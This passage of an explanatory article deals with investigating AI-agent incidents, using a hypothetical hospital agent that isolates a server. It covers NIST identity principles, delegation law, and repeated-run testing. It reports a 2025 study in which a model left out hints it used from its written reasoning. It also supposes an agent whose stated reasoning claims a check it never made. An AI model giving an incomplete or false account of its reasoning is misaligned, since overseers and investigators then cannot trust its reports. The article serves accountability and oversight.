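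NIST followed this in October with ten principles, published in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and it plans to test designs in its laboratory and publish a practical guide. For now, a company can use the principles to question a vendor but has no finished standard to cite.

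Technical standards also won't settle what the chain of authority means in law. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports from a conference panel that the existing law of delegation developed around human representatives, such as estate agents. A human representative can usually explain what they thought they were allowed to do.

### Is the agent's explanation evidence?

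The hospital's agent can produce an explanation too. Suppose its written reasoning includes the sentence "No planned maintenance matches this transfer." Investigators can check this against the record of the agent's actions. If the agent never opened the maintenance calendar, the sentence is false or at best a guess. If the agent did open it, they can check what the calendar contained that night.

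Other parts are harder to check, such as why the agent gave so much weight to the unfamiliar address. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and looked for cases where a model used them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. The rate for newer models may be quite different, but the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete while leaving out something that changed the answer. AI companies also often show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original text, so the hospital might be reading a summary written by a different model.

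Courts listen to human witnesses, who also misremember their reasons. Investigators should likewise treat an agent's reasoning as a useful lead and test it against independent records. It can help them decide which logs to check, but it shouldn't be the only evidence of what the agent did.

Running the agent again can also test its explanation, but the agent may investigate differently the second time, as CLUE can. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw this variation as a serious obstacle to investigating incidents. If the agent leaves the server alone the second time, that doesn't prove that the first run was an unforeseeable accident. If it isolates the server again, its reason may be different.

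Investigators can learn more by running the agent many times. Suppose they give the same version of the agent the saved records 100 times, and it proposes isolating the server in four of those runs. This can't explain the agent's decision on the night, but it suggests that the agent makes this mistake about 4% of the time. A vendor that had tested a similar case once would almost certainly have missed the problem. Ten tests would have had about a one in three chance of revealing it, and 75 a 95% chance. If the agent proposed isolating the server in all 100 runs, a single test would have been enough, and the vendor would have little excuse for missing the problem. Investigators can therefore still judge whether the vendor tested the agent properly, even though the agent's variability makes a single decision harder to explain.

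These tests are possible only if the provider saved the inputs and the laboratory still offers the same version of the model, and the hospital may not control either. Participants in the NIST workshop recommended contracts that include rights to audit suppliers, duties to report incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. The hospital should negotiate these terms before an accident, because afterwards each company has a reason to withhold its records.

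An independent investigator could help when the companies disagree. In September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, US Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no power to regulate. It probably wouldn't investigate an incident as small as a three-hour outage at one hospital.
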